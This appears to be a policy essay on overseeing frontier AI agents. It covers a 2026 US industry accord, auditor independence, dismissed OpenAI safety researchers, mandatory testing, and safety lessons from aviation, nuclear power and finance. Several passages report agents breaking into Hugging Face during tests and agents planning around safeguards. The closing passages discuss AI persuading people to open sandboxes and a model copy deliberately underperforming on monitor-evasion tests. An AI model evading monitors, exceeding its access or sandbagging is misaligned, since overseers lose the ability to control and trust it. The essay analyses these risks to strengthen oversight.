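For now, US federal policy relies on an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", though the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

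In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. The controls should include ways to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the part most relevant to agents. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets the minimum standards for its own controls, so an auditor can confirm that a company meets a weak standard without making anyone safer.

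### How well companies have kept their promises

Earlier pledges give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing and security. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights (the files someone would need to copy a model) was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The low scores partly reflect secrecy, but outsiders could still verify only about half of what the companies had promised.

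Independent ratings have also been low. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest mark, 35%. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, but no company scored above a D for preparing for existential risks. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and some company responses, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules. Its grades are best read as informed opinion about what companies disclose, with limited evidence about how their models behave.

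Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It instead promised regular risk reports, published safety goals and, in some cases, outside review.

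The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Promises like these are least dependable when competition is fierce, which is probably when the public would most want developers to keep them. If Anthropic is right that it doesn't work for one developer to pause alone, that is also a good reason for a rule that binds every developer at once.

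### Access, independence and payment

Outside evaluators such as METR and government institutes such as AISI test many models before release, but the developer usually decides what they see and for how long. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's new models had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model may find a failure without learning why it happened. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the developer built it. An evaluator testing an agent would also need its scaffolding, permissions and operating logs.

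Developers can restrict what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in 2025 that its report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR avoids taking payment from developers for its evaluations but still needs their cooperation.

Auditors who depend on their clients for money have a worse record than those who don't. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audits.

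An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a more thorough remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the change in payment mattered by itself. The accord leaves each AI company to hire its own auditor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also left companies to hire their own verifiers, but it added government licensing and a yearly review of the verifiers' independence.

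### The researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

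The researchers dispute this. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them blamed the dismissals on "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

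Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator what it needs. Whatever happened, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell METR.

US nuclear workers can speak privately to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, and federal law forbids their employers to punish them for raising safety concerns. California's SB 53 protects only some AI company employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it doesn't cover private evaluators. Lawmakers could extend this protection to licensed evaluators and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

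### The case for mandatory testing

In December 2026 Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that these models deserve direct public scrutiny because their abilities may be new, their risks are less well understood, and governments have relevant expertise and secret data. A government can test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons without telling a private company the right answers. Microsoft also wants every agent to have an accountable owner and narrow permissions, and high-consequence systems to have an external "safety brake". Microsoft sells identity and security software, so it could profit from some of these rules, but that doesn't make the rules wrong.

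A stronger reason to make testing mandatory is that other people bear much of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. A mandatory test would also apply to careless developers, who are the least likely to volunteer for one. But the breach happened while OpenAI was still testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. Rules that cover internal use, as those in the SAFE AI Act would, are therefore more useful against this kind of accident.

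Cost is a fairly weak objection to outside assessment, at least for the largest developers. If an assessment cost $20 million, that would be 0.2% of the $10 billion in AI spending that put a developer in the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act. Delay could cost much more, since a competitor might release first. A national rule that delayed every frontier developer equally would reduce that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

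A slow or understaffed regulator is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one plan for mandatory tests would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If five developers each released six models a year and each test took six weeks, CAISI would have to complete 30 tests a year, with three or four usually under way at once. That seems feasible for a well-funded agency. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

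Legislation is slow as well. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but introducing a bill is easier than passing and implementing it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 6- to 23-fold in that time. Congress can partly address this by setting duties and powers in the statute and leaving the technical tests to a regulator that can update them. The SAFE AI Act would also make emergency powers available almost immediately.

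Companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Microsoft wants regulators to build on industry's existing practices, which would save time but could also make those practices the most that regulators require. Defenders of regulation can reply that companies already write nearly all the rules under the voluntary system. Regulatory capture is still worth guarding against, since a bad law may be harder to replace than a bad voluntary commitment. Published test results, limits on officials taking industry jobs, and funding that companies can't withdraw would help.

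Mandatory testing could also entrench the largest developers, because start-ups have less money to cover lawyers and months of delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. OpenAI would have been among the companies best able to get a licence. Limiting the testing requirement to very large developers protects start-ups, but a cheaper training method could let a small company below the size threshold build an equally dangerous model. A better rule might keep the threshold but let the regulator add any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities.

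## How far the comparison with mature fields holds

Many people who work on AI policy recommend borrowing from older industries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, drew the parallel with aviation, medicines and nuclear power at ITU's *AI Governance Day* in 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* makes a similar case for learning from nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, find that AI developers' safety frameworks often lack the rigour of other high-risk industries, and propose combining established methods with newer ones for AI. The argument they share runs roughly as follows:

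1. Other fields have had to manage complex and dangerous technologies.
2. Certain practices made those technologies safer.
3. AI agents resemble those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. Developers and deployers of agents should therefore adapt those practices.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth follows only if the practices are worth what they cost.

### Whether the practices made older fields safer

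The older fields also faced complex and dangerous systems, but people who compare AI agents with them tend to pick fields that turned out well. Finance had risk committees, auditors and regulators, and still had the crisis of 2008. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems, including nuclear plants, will have disasters whatever the precautions, because their parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to respond. An agent with access to many other systems would probably belong in this group too.

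Commercial aviation has the best long-run record. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of dying has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

These figures, from *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) and MIT News, amount to a 39-fold improvement in about fifty years. Fatal accidents have also become rarer, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. The totals vary a good deal from year to year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 38.7 million flights in 2025, up from seven accidents and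 244 deaths the year before.

Better engineering deserves much of the credit. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, for example. But engineering is hard to separate from risk management. Engineers had already invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, but US regulators made it compulsory on large airliners only after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974.

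Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much aviation safety depends on things other than the aircraft. Airlines everywhere buy from Boeing and Airbus, yet in 2008–15 the risk of death per boarding was about 1 in 20 million in the richest countries and 1 in 1 million in the least developed. Risk management can't explain all of this twentyfold gap, because poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports.

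In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on US airlines 80% by 2007, and regulators and airlines studied past crashes together to decide what to fix first. The risk of death per flight fell about 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56 million in 2007–15. Airlines keep an aircraft for twenty years or more, so new designs probably account for only part of such a quick improvement. But 1994–96 was an unusually bad period, and the rate would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

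Taken together, aviation's practices seem to work, but there is much less evidence for any one of them because the industry adopted many at around the same time. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is a rare case in which researchers tested an oversight practice against a control group. In nuclear power, severe accidents are too rare to show a clear trend. Even aviation, the industry with the best record, doesn't always follow its own methods. IATA worries that late accident investigations are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

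### Six ways in which agents are different

Engineers can calculate how fast a crack will grow in an aircraft wing. If it takes 20,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, an inspection every 10,000 flights gives mechanics two chances to find it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model. Barrett and colleagues explain that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where failures come from broken parts, behaviour is mostly deterministic and the system doesn't learn. AI systems often don't meet these conditions, so inspection schedules and calculated failure rates transfer badly. Payment caps, staged approval and accident investigation transfer well because they don't require anyone to predict how the model will fail.

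Agents also have open-ended uses. An airliner's certificate covers particular weights, speeds and altitudes, but the same agent may process invoices and write software, so a general certificate of safety would mean little. Drug regulation is a better model. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else takes on more of the responsibility. Similarly, a safety case for an agent that pays invoices in one office can be useful, as long as the employer blocks other uses or assesses them separately.

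Frequent replacement is a problem for any slow approval process. If approval takes six months and the developer replaces the model after four, the regulator will always be approving an old model. Long service records also lose much of their value. Limits outside the model, such as a spending cap at the bank, stay in place when the model changes. Medical regulation offers a partial solution for approvals. A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including how the manufacturer will test them, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reapply for each update. This suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee, but such a plan would be harder to write for a model whose new abilities surprise its developer.

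Like copies of an AI agent, thousands of aircraft can share one design, but they usually meet the conditions that expose a flaw one at a time, while a bad model update can affect every office on the same afternoon. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Backup copies would share the flaw, but releasing updates in stages helps. If an update causes one stray £3,000 payment in every office, sending it to 10,000 offices costs £30 million, but sending it to 100 first and waiting a day costs £300,000. The power to ground a whole fleet also transfers well to AI agents, and an agent's supplier could use it within minutes.

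Aviation and nuclear power, like AI, have to deal with adversaries as well as accidents. *Security in the Civil Nuclear and Aviation Sectors* describes how both plan for terrorists. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, in AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), points out that many fields deal only with accidents and natural events, and recommends learning from cybersecurity instead. But the regular exercises in which US nuclear plants have to defend themselves against mock attackers also carry over well to prompt injection. The results go out of date much faster for agents, because few people can attack a nuclear plant, whereas anyone who can email an AI office assistant can try new wording on it every hour.

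The hardest difference to handle is that an agent may recognise a safeguard and plan around it. Mechanical parts can't do this, so the best precedents involve people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Safeguards that the agent can't alter, a division of powers between agents, and unannounced checks should still help. A good record on a familiar test is much weaker evidence, and so is the agent's own account of what it did. Casper and Mindermann add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the overseer too.

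Tucker and colleagues object to describing agents in such human terms. They argue that agents' messages reflect what is plausible given the training data and the context, and that readers should not infer intentions from them. That is a reasonable warning for investigators, who might otherwise take an agent's explanation at face value. It matters less for choosing safeguards, because a check that an agent repeatedly gets past has failed whether or not the agent intended anything.

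### Is finance the closest comparison?

Finance shares more of these features with AI agents than aviation or nuclear power does:

| Feature of agents | Aviation | Nuclear power | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical model of failure | Mainly for software and human error | Mainly for human error | Yes, for markets and borrowers |
| Open-ended uses | No | No | Partly, through new products |
| Frequent replacement | No | No | Yes, for trading software |
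| Many copies with the same flaw | Yes, in fleets | Partly, in standard designs | Partly, when banks use similar models |
| Adversaries | Yes, but attacks are rare | Yes, but attacks are rare | Yes, every day |
| Planning around safeguards | Only by people | Only by people | Only by people, but often |

Murray also prefers finance to nuclear power as a source of ideas, because nuclear technology changes slowly while a trading firm can lose millions in seconds. Murray recommends giving each kind of risk a named owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. An AI developer could do this within a month.

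Finance also has long experience with insiders who understand the controls. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing unauthorised bets made by one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He had previously worked in the department that processed and checked trades. He hid his bets behind fake trades that appeared to cancel out the risk, and withdrew the fakes before anyone could confirm them. An internal inquiry counted more than 70 alerts that the bank had failed to follow up properly.

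Banks guard against this by confirming trades directly with the other party. Many also make traders take two weeks off in a row, so that a colleague handles their positions and may notice something odd. The employer could likewise ask suppliers what they have received instead of relying on the assistant's ledger, and once a year give the assistant's work to a clerk or a different model for two weeks.

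The comparison with finance has two large weaknesses. Finance has the worst record of the three fields, and its main protection, capital, works because the losses are financial. A bank's shareholders can absorb a bad loan, but no amount of capital would undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. Murray recognises that much of the harm from AI could fall on society instead of the developer, and suggests environmental risk assessment as a model for such cases.

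Finance is therefore the best source of ideas for the accounts office, where most errors cost money and happen often enough to be counted. For a developer whose agents could cause deaths, aviation's independent investigations and nuclear power's layers of defence are more useful, even though aircraft and reactors are less like agents. Murray dismisses nuclear power too quickly. Its licensing process fits AI poorly because nuclear technology changes slowly, but automatic shutdowns work just as well for new technology.

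### The cost of caution

Critics of safety regulation often point to nuclear power. US reactors completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those from the early 1970s. If regulation caused most of that increase, it may have kept the industry safe but made it too expensive for all but a few to expand. Strict rules can also cause deaths indirectly, as when utilities burned coal instead of building reactors and the air pollution killed people.

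The physicist Bernard Cohen made the case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that new requirements during the 1970s raised the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% and the length of piping by 50%. The rules also changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while interest on their loans accumulated.

Later research found a more mixed picture. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of US construction data. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. This doesn't fully answer Cohen, because regulatory delays can be recorded as labour costs, such as a supervisor's wages during a three-week wait for a regulator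 to approve a revised drawing.

International comparisons suggest that safety rules don't inevitably make nuclear plants expensive. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that construction costs had risen much less in France than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea, where the same companies built standard designs repeatedly. Critics objected that these figures left out interest during construction, which can be a large part of the cost of a delayed plant. South Korea is also a questionable example of building safely at low cost, because investigators there discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

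Regulation clearly raised US nuclear costs, but it is unlikely to have been the only major cause, and some of the increase came from how regulators introduced the rules. AI regulators could avoid the worst increases by applying new requirements to the next model rather than one already being tested, except in an emergency. Standard ways to log actions or issue credentials would also spread the cost over many products. Changing software is also much cheaper than tearing out concrete at a nuclear plant.

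British nuclear operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* treats as equivalent to their legal duty. This means they must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a clerk's check on new suppliers costs the office £6,000 a year and prevents an expected £5,000 of losses. An ordinary cost-benefit test would narrowly reject the check, but the British rule would normally require it. A second clerk who costs £30,000 and prevents another £500 of losses would fail both tests. The ordinary test is probably good enough for the office's invoices, but the stricter one is more appropriate where other people bear the risk.

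Some safety spending may also pay for itself. Casper and Mindermann report that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security has become a barrier to adoption, so a developer that can show its agent is dependable should sell more. Older evidence suggests that legal liability for harm need not stifle innovation. A study cited in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* found that low to moderate liability costs encouraged research and development, and that only very high costs discouraged it. That study concerned ordinary products, so it is weaker evidence about technologies that could cause enormous losses.

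### How much borrowing is enough

Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, wants to start with existing practices from other fields. "We are not starting from zero," Lu said in a panel press release, citing incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But Lu also thinks these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor, and wants new ones that cover both the AI and the system around it. In its brief, the panel reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers but recommends none of them.

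Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident in familiar methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb failures and recover, over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence. On this view, agencies that already regulate banks or hospitals should mostly handle agents in those sectors. One advantage is that a bank supervisor knows what a wrong payment costs, and an AI regulator may not. But sector rules don't cover AI developers. No bank or hospital regulator was responsible for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

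People who worry much more about advanced AI also support resilience. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate priority in 2026, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone wasn't enough. They also estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so it can't be withdrawn from use the way a fleet of aircraft can be grounded. Hospitals, banks and software companies have to prepare for attacks by people who use such models.

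Tucker and colleagues would rely more on corporate liability. They quote the UN panel's concern that it can be difficult to prove what caused a loss, define reasonable care, and collect damages that exceed what one company can pay. A 1957 US law partly addresses the last problem for nuclear power. Each reactor owner buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the owners have to contribute. The insurance and contributions together make about $16 billion available. The arrangement also gives every owner a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. Frontier developers could create a similar pool, but with only a handful of members it would spread the cost less widely.

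Some researchers think practices borrowed from mature fields will fail against systems more capable than the people overseeing them. At a meeting at UN headquarters in September, Bengio said it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will get through people's defences "if capabilities continue and we don't solve alignment." According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he considers cybersecurity and monitoring necessary but not sufficient, partly because an AI system could persuade a person to help it. Even a perfectly isolated sandbox gives little protection if the system can persuade someone to open it.

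In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They argue that such AI would combine the difficulties of nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security. Reactors can run out of control faster than people can react, engineers often can't repair a probe after launch, and attackers search for flaws that designers missed. Most importantly, they argue that aviation became safe through decades of investigating crashes that killed thousands of people, and that this method works only if people survive each disaster and can correct the mistake.

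This objection is strong if a single failure could be both worldwide and permanent, but weak for the failures that agents cause today. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the investigation produced lessons in the usual way. Nobody has comparable evidence about systems much more capable than their overseers, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether their method would work for such systems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon these systems will arrive and whether smaller accidents will happen first that people can learn from. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that they will, though OpenAI's staff missed several chances to learn from the earlier signs.

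A nuclear plant must eventually shut down if its required safety equipment is unavailable, and a developer could treat its monitors the same way. Before giving a new model access to outside systems, the developer would have testers instruct a copy of the model to get past the monitors. If the copy succeeded too often, the model would not get access until the developer had improved the monitors. However, if the copy deliberately held back, the test would make the monitors look better than they are.
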